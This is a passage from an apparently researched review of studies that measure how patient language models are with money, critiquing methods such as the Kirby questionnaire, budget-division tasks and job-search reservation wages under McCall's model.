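With the default persona, the models' k is five to eight times lower than that of the human controls. An eightfold gap amounts to only six of the 27 answers, since a perfectly consistent chooser waits in 12 questions with a k of 0.013 and in 18 with a k of 0.0016. *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports a correlation of −0.98 between the share of patient answers and the logarithm of k, which means the score is little more than a count of patient answers. The identical scores of Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude are weak evidence that the three are equally patient, because the next basic scores below and above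 theirs are 0.0006 and 0.0039.

The human figure also varies between samples. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (Yamamoto, McDonald and Read, 2025) used the same 27 questions in two experiments. Average k was 0.038 and 0.025 in the United States, and 0.009 and 0.012 in Japan. All four averages are well above the models' scores, though a few very impatient people can raise such averages a lot.

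A model can score high consistency without weighing money against time. The premium for waiting rises from 2–3% at the lowest level of k to about 175% at the highest, while the delay shrinks from several months to one week. A model that ignored the dates and waited whenever the later sum was at least 30% larger would therefore score a k of 0.0039 with 100% consistency.

### The heroin-user persona

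The Qwen models' default persona was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so even the default scores come from a model imitating a person. The other persona was a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years, was in outpatient treatment with buprenorphine and had a high-school education. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took these details from the average participant in the 1999 study.

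The heroin-user persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, compared with a factor of about two between the groups of people. Either recall of the published finding or the common belief that drug users are impulsive could explain this. The change is also small. Changing one or two answers can move a consistent chooser's k from 0.0016 to 0.0025, or from 0.0025 to 0.0041, and each model gave two to four answers that were inconsistent with its own k.

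When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, Qwen3-8B in the role of a heroin user chose the delayed reward in 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that delaying gratification might help with recovery. If this came from its training data, it came from writing about addiction treatment rather than from Kirby and colleagues' finding that heroin users discount delayed rewards more steeply than non-users.

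### Searching for the switching amount

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then kept the immediate amount and the delay from each question and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one. A program searched for the exact dollar at which the model changed its answer by repeatedly halving the range. It tried the middle amount, then moved down if the model chose to wait and up if it did not. Most of these amounts appear in no published questionnaire, so memorised answers would be less useful.

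| Model and persona | Standard k | Switches, one-word answers | Median k | Switches, with reasoning | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

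Qwen3-4B with the default persona has a median k of 0.018 in the search, seven times its score on the published questions and higher than the human controls' 0.013. The model's two scores may differ because it recognised the published questions and answered them more patiently than questions with unfamiliar amounts.

However, some of the gap could arise without any recognition. If a model prefers $85 in seven days to $31 now, we know only that its k is below 0.25 for that question. If it would also wait for $60 but not for $59, its k there is about 0.13, yet the standard scoring counts its answer as fully consistent with a k of 0.0025. The chooser who waits for any premium of 30% or more would have a k of 0.043 on the one-week questions and 0.0016 on the longest one. Its median k would be only 0.005, so such a rule explains the scatter in Qwen3-4B's results better than it explains their high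 level.

To test for recognition, researchers could multiply both amounts in a question by the same number. A choice between $88 today and $93.50 in 157 days has the same k as the original but different figures. The search changed the premium along with the figures, so it cannot separate their effects.

The cases where the search found no switch are also ambiguous. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat them as extreme present bias, which is right for some of them. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was immediate access to the money. But Qwen3-8B's standard score of 0.0016 at 93% consistency means that it chose the later amount in at least 16 of the published questions, and the search found a switch in only eight. In at least eight questions, then, the model chose the published later amount but the search found no switch, so the missing switches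 there cannot mean that it always chose the immediate amount. With reasoning and the heroin-user persona, the same model chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

Some of the switches the search found may be accidents. Qwen3-4B, answering as a heroin user with reasoning turned on, took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925. Its reasoning favoured taking the $47 both times. The search repeatedly halves the range of amounts, which works only if a model that waits for one amount also waits for every larger amount. If the answers flip irregularly, the search still ends at one of the flips and calculates k from it, in this case 0.117.

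### Naming an equivalent amount

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) put 14 questions from an international survey to seven models: five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They compared each model's median answer over 100 sessions with the median answers of people in 53 countries. They told each model that there was no right answer, that the researcher wanted the model's own preference and that no calculation was necessary.

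Two of the questions ask for an indifference point directly. The model has to name the amount X in one year, and the amount Y in ten years, that would be as attractive as $100 now. With present bias, the two answers mean that

100 = β × δ × X and 100 = β × δ¹⁰ × Y

Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and β is then 100/(δX). Across the countries and models together, the median answers were $200 and $1,000, which give an annual δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60. The models' median answers were much lower, at $105 and $259. Since $100 grows to $259 in ten years at 10% a year, at least one model may have calculated an investment return even though the instructions discouraged calculation.

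Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for four of the models. This means valuing a dollar next year more than a dollar today, and being willing to give up $100 now for, say, $99 in a year. That makes little sense for money, because anyone who wants $100 next year can take it now and keep it. People who don't trust themselves not to spend the money could have a reason to wait, but that reason doesn't apply to a model.

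The paper's table of answers does not support these values. A δ above 1 requires X to be larger than Y, but the models' median answers were $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten. With those answers, the formula gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97 for every model. The reported values are more likely to come from a calculation error than from a preference for later money.

Gemini's β of 1.13 fits answers in the table. If X is $100 and Y is $310, δ is 0.88 and β is 1.13. These values imply no extra payment for waiting one year but about 13% for each year after that. A β above 1 raises the value of any delayed payment. Someone with this preference would rather have $100 tomorrow than today, would feel the same way the next day, and might never collect the money. Erdem and Ashok take the result as a sign of poor reasoning, but Gemini may have treated "equally attractive" as meaning "equal".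 Two parameters can always fit two answers exactly, so the fit leaves no error that could show that the formula doesn't describe the model.

A third question offers a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, a return of about 12% for waiting one month. The seven models split five to two, so at least two chose the $3,400. Yet no model had named a return above 10% for waiting a whole year. At least two models were therefore much less patient when choosing between two amounts than when naming one.

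### Dividing a budget between two dates

In a budget task, the chooser divides a fixed sum between two dates instead of picking one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between a payment today and a payment in one month. They repeated this with 25 pairs of exchange rates between points and money, and ran the whole set 100 times. They also included the tasks in an experiment with 347 Americans.

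The researchers first checked whether the 25 divisions could all come from one set of preferences. Suppose that in one task a point buys $1 today or $2 in a month, and the chooser takes $80 today and $40 later. In another task a point buys $2 today or $1 in a month, and the chooser takes $40 today and $80 later. Each choice uses all 100 points, but in each task the other combination would have used only 80, leaving 20 points to buy more money. The first choice therefore implies a preference for $80 today and $40 later, and the second implies the reverse. No utility function that increases with money allows both choices, and the pair violates GARP, the consistency condition from Afriat's theorem.

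The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction of the budget at which they disappear, so a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. In the example, the rejected combinations cost 80 points, so cutting both budgets to 80 points removes the contradiction and the CCEI is 0.80.

GPT-3.5's average score in the time task was 0.997, compared with 0.985 for people, and 89 of its 100 runs had no GARP violations. The test could detect random answers, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. GPT-3.5 also responded more than people did to changes in the exchange rates, so it was not just making the same division every time.

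Chen and colleagues then estimated how much weight GPT-3.5 and people put on today's payment, where 0.5 means both dates count equally. The weight was 0.504 for GPT-3.5 and 0.513 for people, so GPT-3.5 was more patient on this measure. These weights correspond to monthly discount factors (δ) of 0.984 and 0.949, or annual discount rates of about 21% and 87%.

It is doubtful that this was patience, because GPT-3.5 seems to have divided its points in much the same way in every task in the experiment. In the other three tasks, it divided points between two risky assets, between itself and another person, and between meat and tomatoes, and its estimated weights were 0.508, 0.512 and 0.501. The curvature parameter of its utility function was also similar in all four tasks, between 0.47 and 0.52, while people's ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

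A simple rule would produce these numbers. If a chooser divides the points in proportion to what each point buys, the weight and the curvature parameter are both exactly 0.5. When a point buys $1 today or $3 in a month, for example, the chooser puts 25 points on today and 75 on next month. This chooser would have a CCEI of 1 without considering the dates. Chen and colleagues do not test this rule, and the model may have used another that gives similar results. But a high CCEI is compatible with a time preference, a textbook formula or a habit of dividing things in proportion.

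Consistency also depended on how the task was presented. When the researchers gave the same prices as points per dollar instead of dollars per point, the average CCEI in the time task fell to 0.884, and GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to prices. When the model chose from a list of 11 possible divisions, the CCEI was 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the format was unfamiliar, the model defaulted to phrases that are common in its training text, such as an equal split. If so, the orderly choices in the original format may partly result from that format's wide use in experiments.

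### More patient than people, or less?

In most of these tests, language models look more patient than people, but Goli and Singh, and Ross and colleagues, found them less patient. The results are easier to compare as amounts of money, so the table shows how much a chooser would need to receive a year from now to give up $100 today.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, dollar version | $219 (GPT-4) | $104 to $130 |
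| Erdem and Ashok | $100 to $110 | about $200 |
| Chen and colleagues | about $121 (GPT-3.5) | about $187 |
| Kirby, standard scoring | $158 to $191 | $575 |
| Kirby, search with one-word answers | $757 (Qwen3-4B) | $575 |
| Fish and colleagues | $103 to $113 | no comparison |

The Kirby rows use the default persona and extend the hyperbolic curve past 186 days, the longest delay in the questionnaire. The row for Chen and colleagues compounds a one-month rate over a year.

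The figures for people range from $104 to $575. GPT-4's $219 is impatient compared with $104 but patient compared with $575, so the conflict is largely about how patient people are. Yamamoto and colleagues found that 58% of Americans in one experiment preferred a month's income now to twice as much in a year, which means most of them had a discount rate of at least 100%.

The amounts and delays explain part of the spread. The rewards in the Kirby questionnaire are at most $85, and people usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The shape of the discount curve also affects the figures. The human controls' $575 for a year comes from a hyperbolic curve, but compounding their first-month rate over 12 months gives about $5,200.

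Ross and colleagues reached the opposite result from Erdem and Ashok, although both teams gave models questions similar to the ones people had answered. Differences between the human benchmarks therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

Newer models may be more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the larger sum was $100,000, a return of about 18% a year, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 62.5%. At $300,000, both always chose it. A model with GPT-4's 2023 rate of 119% would have turned down both larger sums. But a model's age cannot explain why GPT-3.5 mostly took the earlier payment in Goli and Singh's choices and, in the same year, treated the two dates almost equally in the budget task.

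The role in the prompt does not separate the studies that found impatience from those that found patience either. Goli and Singh's survey participant looked impatient, while Chen and colleagues' human decision maker and the employed 35-year-old in the Kirby test looked patient, though all three are human roles. Roles do change the answers within a study, so they may still account for some of the differences between studies.

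The two results for Qwen3-4B are the most informative, because the model, persona, delays and discounting formula are the same in both. Measured by k, the model is about five times as patient as the human controls on its standard Kirby score, but less patient than they are on its median in the search. The results differ only in the later amounts the model saw and how the researchers estimated k from its answers, and these differences were enough to reverse the comparison with people.

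## Inferring patience from job-search decisions

In the job-search prompts of Cook and colleagues, a model plays an unemployed worker who has to accept or reject a wage offer, rather than comparing two dated payments. Rejecting the offer costs money today and may bring a better wage later, so a patient worker should hold out for more. The researchers found the lowest wage each model would accept and calculated δ from it. This calculation relies on John McCall's theory of how a worker with a given δ would choose.

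### The McCall model

Each day, McCall's unemployed worker gets one job offer, with a wage w drawn at random from a distribution the worker knows. The worker can accept and earn w every day from then on, with no more offers, or reject it, collect a benefit b for the day and get a new offer tomorrow. The worker can't save, and cares about the amount of money but not about risk. Cook and colleagues add a chance p that everything ends on any given day, for example because the worker dies. The model is a standard teaching example. QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, a lesson from an online economics course, uses it to introduce dynamic programming, a way of solving problems that unfold over time.

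A dollar tomorrow is worth δ today if the worker is still alive to receive it, and the chance of that is 1 − p. The two factors always appear together, so it is convenient to write s = δ(1 − p). A job at wage w is then worth

w + sw + s²w + … = w/(1 − s)

The reservation wage w* is the offer at which accepting and rejecting are worth the same. Tomorrow, the worker will accept any offer above w* and reject any offer below it, and rejecting is always worth w*/(1 − s). On average, tomorrow's position is therefore worth E[max(w, w*)]/(1 − s), where E stands for the average over all possible offers. Rejecting today's offer gives b now and that position tomorrow, so

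w*/(1 − s) = b + s × E[max(w, w*)]/(1 − s)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − s, and splitting max(w, w*) into w* and any excess over it, gives

w* − b = [s/(1 − s)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

The left side is what the worker loses today by rejecting an offer of w*. The right side is the average improvement that tomorrow's offer would bring, added up over all the days the worker would enjoy it. *Lecture 4* (2014), university lecture notes on job search, gives the same equation without the chance of ending.

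### From a reservation wage to a discount factor

To find δ from an observed w*, the researcher solves the equation for s. If G stands for the average improvement E[max(w − w*, 0)], then

s = (w* − b)/(w* − b + G) and δ = s/(1 − p)

For normally distributed offers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, G equals σ × (φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))), where z = (w* − μ)/σ, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

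Suppose the benefit is $60 a day, offers have a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, and p is 0.05. If a model accepts offers above $80 and rejects those below, then z is −1 and G is $21.67. This gives s = 20/41.67 = 0.48 and δ = 0.48/0.95 = 0.51. Other reservation wages give these values:

| Reservation wage w* | Average improvement G | s | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40.17 | 0 | 0 |
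| $70 | $30.59 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| $80 | $21.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| $90 | $13.96 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| $100 | $7.98 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| $110 | $3.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| $114 | $2.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| $120 | $1.67 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

A worker who cares only about today (δ = 0) accepts any wage above the $60 benefit, and one who values all days equally (δ = 1) holds out for $114. No δ between 0 and 1 explains a reservation wage of $120, so a worker who insisted on that much would have to value later money more than money today, or be making a mistake. A reservation wage below $60 makes no sense at any δ, because the worker could collect the benefit every day instead.

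Near the top of the range, a small difference in reservation wage corresponds to a large difference in annual discount rate. A worker with a discount rate of 100% a year has a daily δ of 0.998 and a reservation wage of $113.69, while a perfectly patient worker's reservation wage is $114.05. All discount rates between 0% and 100% a year therefore produce reservation wages within 36 cents of each other. If the offers were a dollar apart, the test could not distinguish a perfectly patient worker from one with a discount rate of about 600% a year. In this scenario, a job search measured in days can detect only extreme impatience.

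### How the Federal Reserve study found the thresholds

Cook and colleagues ran the job search on eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters and came from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers left out proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude because outsiders can't fully reproduce results from them. The eight models tested are much weaker than today's leading models, which might search more competently.

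Each experiment used one set of values for b, μ, σ and p, one wording of the prompt and a schedule of wage offers. One of the three wordings described the job search itself, and the other two recast it as selling something in a market. Each prompt showed the model a single offer, never the whole schedule, and required a yes or no answer. The model could therefore produce a consistent threshold only by treating the separate prompts in the same way.

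Real answers don't switch cleanly from no to yes as offers rise. A language model might reject most offers under $90 but accept one at $74, or turn down an offer of $120. The researchers called these deviations "trembling hand" errors and fitted a statistical model with three parameters, which are a switching point, the chance of accepting an offer below it and the chance of accepting an offer above it. They compared this with a simpler model in which the chance of accepting is the same for every offer.

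An experiment had to meet three criteria to count as having a reservation wage:

1. The switching model describes the answers better than the simpler one, after a penalty for its extra parameters.
2. The chance of accepting is higher above the switching point than below it.
3. The error rate is below 50% on each side.

The penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals the number of parameters times ln n, minus twice the log-likelihood of the answers, where n is the number of answers. A lower BIC is better. Suppose a model is given 20 offers, accepts one of the ten below the switching point and accepts nine of the ten above it. The switching model has a log-likelihood of −6.5 and a BIC of 22.0. The simpler model, with a 50% chance of accepting every offer, has a log-likelihood of −13.9 and a BIC of 30.7, so the switching model is better by this measure despite the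 two errors.

Now suppose the language model accepts 18 of the 20 offers and rejects only the lowest and one near the top. The simpler statistical model is preferred because it has the lower score, 16.0 against 16.8, so the experiment yields no reservation wage. Cook and colleagues describe this outcome as random choice, but a language model that accepts nearly everything isn't choosing at random. If all the offers were above its threshold, accepting them all would be correct.

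The researchers then searched numerically for the δ that would produce each reservation wage. Their regressions pool all three wordings, and the sample sizes show how many experiments remained after each stage. The last column is the δ that these regressions predict for the job-search wording when b, μ, σ and p are at their average values and the benefit is below the mean wage.

| Model | Parameters | Experiments with a w* | Of these, with a δ | Predicted δ, job search |
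|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1,080 | 874 (81%) | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 1,030 | 736 (71%) | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 1,044 | 626 (60%) | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 1,029 | 700 (68%) | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 14 billion | 758 | 324 (43%) | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 618 | 273 (44%) | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 226 | 186 (82%) | 0.44 |
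| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 134 | almost none | none |

Gemma 3 had a reservation wage in nearly every experiment. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any offer, including many below the benefit. OLMo 2 accepted too few offers. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted offers below the benefit, which is a mistake at every δ. The larger models did so less often.

The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version, although Microsoft trained them for mathematics and logic. This may be because the equation for w* has to be solved by trial and error. A model that tries to recalculate the value of waiting each time it sees an offer can get different answers, while a model that answers immediately may apply one rough cut-off throughout. If so, the ordinary version's cleaner thresholds show that it is more consistent, but not that it reasons better about economics.

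### How patient the models looked

Average δ fell between 0.2 and 0.8 for most combinations of model and wording. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that these values don't match the usual human estimates. If asked directly, the same models might well have accepted a small premium for waiting a year, as the models in the EconEvals patience test did.

Only the job-search prompt measures time in days. Both recast prompts use "periods", so their δ doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. If a period were a year, a δ near 0.8 would be ordinary for people, but one near 0.2 would not.

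The estimates also vary widely for the same model and wording, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many of the estimates are hardly more concentrated than random draws. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that it documents stable discounting patterns. The abstract is more cautious and calls the preferences in the job search "more fragile" than those in simpler games. The abstract of an earlier version, Cook (2025), said that some responses suggested inconsistent preferences.

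Cook and colleagues checked whether δ depended on the details of the scenario, because variation would matter less if it were only noise around a steady value. If δ measures patience, it should stay the same when the benefit or the typical wage changes, because w* changes to compensate. They regressed δ on the wording, the benefit, the mean and spread of offers, the chance of ending, and whether the benefit exceeded the mean offer.

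For each of the seven models with enough data, δ depended on at least one of these. Gemma 3's δ was 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the mean offer. Phi 4's δ fell by 0.21 when the benefit rose by one standard deviation and increased by 0.19 when the mean offer rose by one standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 showed the same pattern.

A simple rule that has nothing to do with time would produce this pattern. The formula can give different degrees of patience for a model that always follows the same rule, such as accepting any offer above the average. In the worked example, this rule gives a w* of $100 and a δ of 0.88. If the benefit rises from $60 to $90, w* stays at $100 but δ falls to 0.59. If the benefit rises to $110, the threshold is below the benefit and no δ exists. If the benefit stays at $60 but the spread of offers shrinks from $20 to $5,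 δ comes out slightly above 1, which is not an admissible value.

The reservation wages give some support to this explanation. In theory, if the benefit and the mean offer both rise by a dollar, w* also rises by a dollar. At least 1 − s of that increase comes from the benefit, so for an impatient worker with a δ of 0.5, the benefit accounts for more than half. Phi 4 Reasoning's average δ was only about 0.55 on the job-search prompt and lower on the others, yet its w* responded mainly to the mean offer. It rose by about $47 when the mean offer increased by one standard deviation and by about $4 when the benefit did. These responses would fit a δ of 0.5 only if the mean offer varied more than ten times as much as the benefit across the scenarios. A threshold tied to the average offer is a more natural explanation.

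Gemma 3 and the two Mistral Small models gave the benefit and the mean offer roughly equal weight, which is closer to what the theory predicts for an impatient worker. For every model, the details of the scenario and the wording explained 83% to 93% of the variation in w*, but only 8% to 60% of the variation in δ. The models' thresholds followed the dollar amounts in the prompt quite closely, but usually not in the way that a fixed δ would require.

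### The prompt already sets the objective

The job-search prompt includes the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your lifetime income." Taken literally, this sets δ at 1, with no preference for early income, because a dollar earned on the hundredth day adds as much to a lifetime total as a dollar earned on the first, provided the worker lives to earn it. The prompt gives the chance of that separately. The same is true of δ in both recast prompts, since the final score in one is based on the total accumulated and the goal in the other is to make as much money as possible.

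This is an inference from the wording of the prompts, and Cook and colleagues treat δ as unknown. But if it is right, every scenario has a correct answer. The answer in the worked example would be $114, and a model with a threshold of $100 would have made a mistake, whatever its own attitude to waiting. The experiment would then be closer to a test of competence than of preference, in the sense used for the choices between two payments.

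The correct threshold hardly changes if "lifetime income" is read, as it often is in economics, as the present value of income, with later amounts discounted at a market interest rate. The threshold falls by about 3 cents at 5% a year, and by only about 10 cents even at 20%.

Setting the threshold too low can reduce expected income only slightly and still look like strong impatience. Before seeing the first offer, a worker with the right threshold can expect a lifetime income of $2,338. A threshold of $100 lowers that by about 3%, and a threshold of $80 by about 10%. Under the formula, the $100 threshold implies a daily δ of 0.88, and the $80 threshold implies 0.51. A model using a rough rule of thumb could therefore earn about 90% of the achievable income and still appear to value money tomorrow about half as much as money today.

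Risk aversion could also lower the threshold, because a job seeker who dislikes uncertainty takes a safe offer sooner. The formula assumes indifference to risk, so it treats this as impatience. The effect is too small to explain the estimates, at least for ordinary levels of risk aversion. In the worked example, a perfectly patient worker whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income would have a threshold of about $110, and the formula would give a δ of 0.98.

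Training may still have made models settle too soon, as Cook and colleagues suspect, and this tendency may persist even when they are instructed otherwise. That could matter to anyone who delegated a search to them. But the tendency need not reflect a trade-off between present and future money, and a δ calculated from it would not predict how the same model chooses between $100 now and $120 in a year.

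One way to find out is to replace "day" with "year" throughout the prompt, keeping every number the same. A model that applies a rule of thumb to the numbers would keep its threshold, but a chooser with an ordinary time preference would lower it a lot, because waiting a year for the next offer is much worse than waiting a day. With a discount rate of 20% a year, w* would fall from about $114 to about $97.

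### The experiments that drop out

Excluding Mistral v0.3, about a third of the experiments with a reservation wage have one that no δ could explain. Cook and colleagues report that in many of these cases the reservation wage was below the benefit. The average δ describes only the remaining experiments, and leaving out the others can bias it in either direction.

Suppose the correct threshold is $114, but a model gives $100 half of the time and $128 the other half. The $100 thresholds each give a δ of 0.88. The $128 thresholds would require a δ of 1.04, so they are excluded. The remaining estimates average 0.88, which makes the model look impatient even though its average threshold is correct.

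Thresholds below the benefit have the opposite effect. If we had to assign a δ to a model with a threshold of $55, the nearest admissible value would be zero, so excluding the experiment raises the average. Since many of the missing experiments are like this, the published averages may overstate how patient the models looked. The reservation wages would show the direction of the errors more clearly than the averages of δ. A researcher could compare each w* with the correct threshold for its scenario and keep every experiment, including those that no δ explains.

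The range of thresholds that correspond to a δ also depends on the scenario. In the worked example it runs from $60 to $114. If the benefit is $110 and nothing else changes, it runs only from $110 to about $126. An error of $10 is then much more likely to put a threshold outside the range, so scenarios with generous benefits contribute fewer estimates. This uneven loss of data could explain part of the apparent effect of the benefit on δ.

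### What economists know about measuring patience this way

Researchers who study human job seekers have less information than Cook and colleagues did, because they usually see only the wages people accept and must infer the offers they reject. *New Methods for Analyzing Structural Models of Labor Force Dynamics* (Flinn and Heckman, 1982) showed that this inference requires an assumption about the shape of the wage distribution, and that the results are sensitive to that assumption. An experiment on a language model avoids the problem because the researcher states the distribution and sees the model's answer to every offer.

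People may also be wrong about the offers they can expect. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026) extends McCall's model to job seekers with mistaken beliefs about wages, who set their reservation wage from those beliefs rather than the true distribution. Someone who expects poor offers will take a low wage however patient they are. A language model has the distribution in its prompt but may not use it correctly, and the formula would again count the difference as impatience.

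Reservation wages can also change without any change in patience. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a motivational message raised reservation wages by 1.9% on average. The effect was concentrated among people whose reservation wage had been below that of their peers, which suggests the message gave them a new point of comparison. In the worked example, a 1.9% rise from $100 would increase the estimated δ from 0.88 to 0.90.

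Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that even perfect data on choices and beliefs cannot determine the discount factor in a broad class of models of decisions over time. Any two discount factors can fit the same choices if each is paired with suitable payoffs. They also cite an earlier result by Charles Manski that someone who ignores the future could behave the same way as someone who plans ahead.

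The worked example shows how this can happen. Three different workers all have a reservation wage of $100:

| Daily δ | Value of a day of unemployment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 0.88 | $60 |
| 1 | −$52 |

The first worker cares only about today but enjoys the free time, and so values a day out of work at $100. The last is perfectly patient but dislikes unemployment so much that a day of it is as bad as losing $52, even with the benefit. Someone who sees only the threshold cannot tell these workers apart. Researchers typically deal with this by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord (2020) note in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*.

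The alternative is to know the payoffs, because choices cannot reveal both the payoffs and the discount factor (δ) without further assumptions (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018). Cook and colleagues' prompts state the benefit and the wage in dollars and tell the model to maximise income, which seems to settle the payoffs. But the same instruction also sets the discount factor, so their estimate assumes that the model follows the prompt in how it values money but not in how it values time. A model that had learned to treat unemployment as bad in itself, as many people do, would accept low offers for that reason, and its δ would look low.

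Abbring and Daljord study a way around the problem that uses changes affecting only the future. If something makes tomorrow better without changing today's payoffs, only a chooser who cares about tomorrow should respond. They prove that such a change generally narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, which may contain more than one. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. For certain stopping problems, in which the chooser decides when to end a process, only one discount factor fits.

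In the job search, widening the spread of offers is such a change. It does not affect today's benefit or today's offer, but it makes waiting more attractive because the worker can accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. In the worked example, increasing the standard deviation from $20 to $30 should raise the threshold by about $11 for a perfectly patient worker, by $6 for one with a δ of 0.88 and by less than $2 for one with a δ of 0.5. A worker who accepts anything above the average would not change their threshold at all.

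Gemma 3's reservation wage rose by about $5 for each standard deviation of this change, and OLMo 2's by about $4. The reservation wages of the two Mistral Small models and all three versions of Phi 4 moved by about a dollar or less, and Mistral v0.3's moved strongly in the wrong direction. Most of the models therefore either discounted the future very steeply or ignored the spread of offers. The second explanation is more likely, at least for the Phi models, because some of the models responded far more to the average offer than a steep discounter would. Gemma 3 is the model most likely to have factored in the chance of a better offer.

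Another solution is to measure the payoffs first, in a setting where the future doesn't matter. Yao, Mela and colleagues did this with mobile-phone customers in *Determining consumers' discount rates with field studies*. They estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90, or about 0.985 a day. At that rate, a dollar received in a year is worth less than half a cent now. Estimates from people's behaviour can therefore be extreme too, though Gemma 3's daily factor of 0.82, or about 0.25 a week, is more extreme.

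The same two steps would work with a language model. The researcher could first set the chance of ending at 100%, so that there is no later period and the model should accept any wage above the benefit. A model that still rejected wages below the average offer would be following a rule unrelated to patience, and one that accepted less than the benefit would be avoiding unemployment for its own sake or making errors. The researcher would then give the full problem only to models that passed this check.

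Even then, a single threshold could not separate general impatience from present bias, because each w* provides one equation and there are two unknowns, β and δ. M. Daniele Paserman used data on American workers' job searches to estimate a model that allows for both, and found substantial hyperbolic discounting, especially among people on low and medium wages. He warns that assuming exponential discounting can bias conclusions about policies for the unemployed. The formula that Cook and colleagues use assumes exponential discounting, so any present bias in a language model's choices would also affect the estimate of its δ.

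## Whether the measured preference is stable

A discount rate describes a model only if the model gives roughly the same answers when the same choice is presented differently. The job-search estimates did poorly on this test because δ changed with the benefit and the typical wage. It makes sense to check whether a model has a single rate before asking where that rate comes from.

### Six consistency tests from research on risk

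The most systematic tests of stability concern risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each question gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the models could answer only with a letter. The tests score each model from 0 to 1.

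| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with a permitted letter | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Picks each of two identical portfolios equally often | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
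| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. The clearest evidence is the independence score, which measures how much adding a bad third portfolio changes the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k), so a score of 1 means no change. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds. It could still prefer the same portfolio as before, but much more or much less strongly.

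All six tests could be adapted to time. For reflexivity, both options would be $100 in a year. For independence, the researcher would offer $100 now or $106 in a year, then add $90 in two years. The portfolio study's scores may not carry over to time preferences. Every model in that study passed the monotonicity test, but GPT-3.5 did not always take the larger of two payments on the same date. Leng and Nguyen's *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* does, however, link risk and time preferences inside several current models.

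### Order and labels

Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Replacing the letters A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, so the cause seems to be the position rather than the letter.

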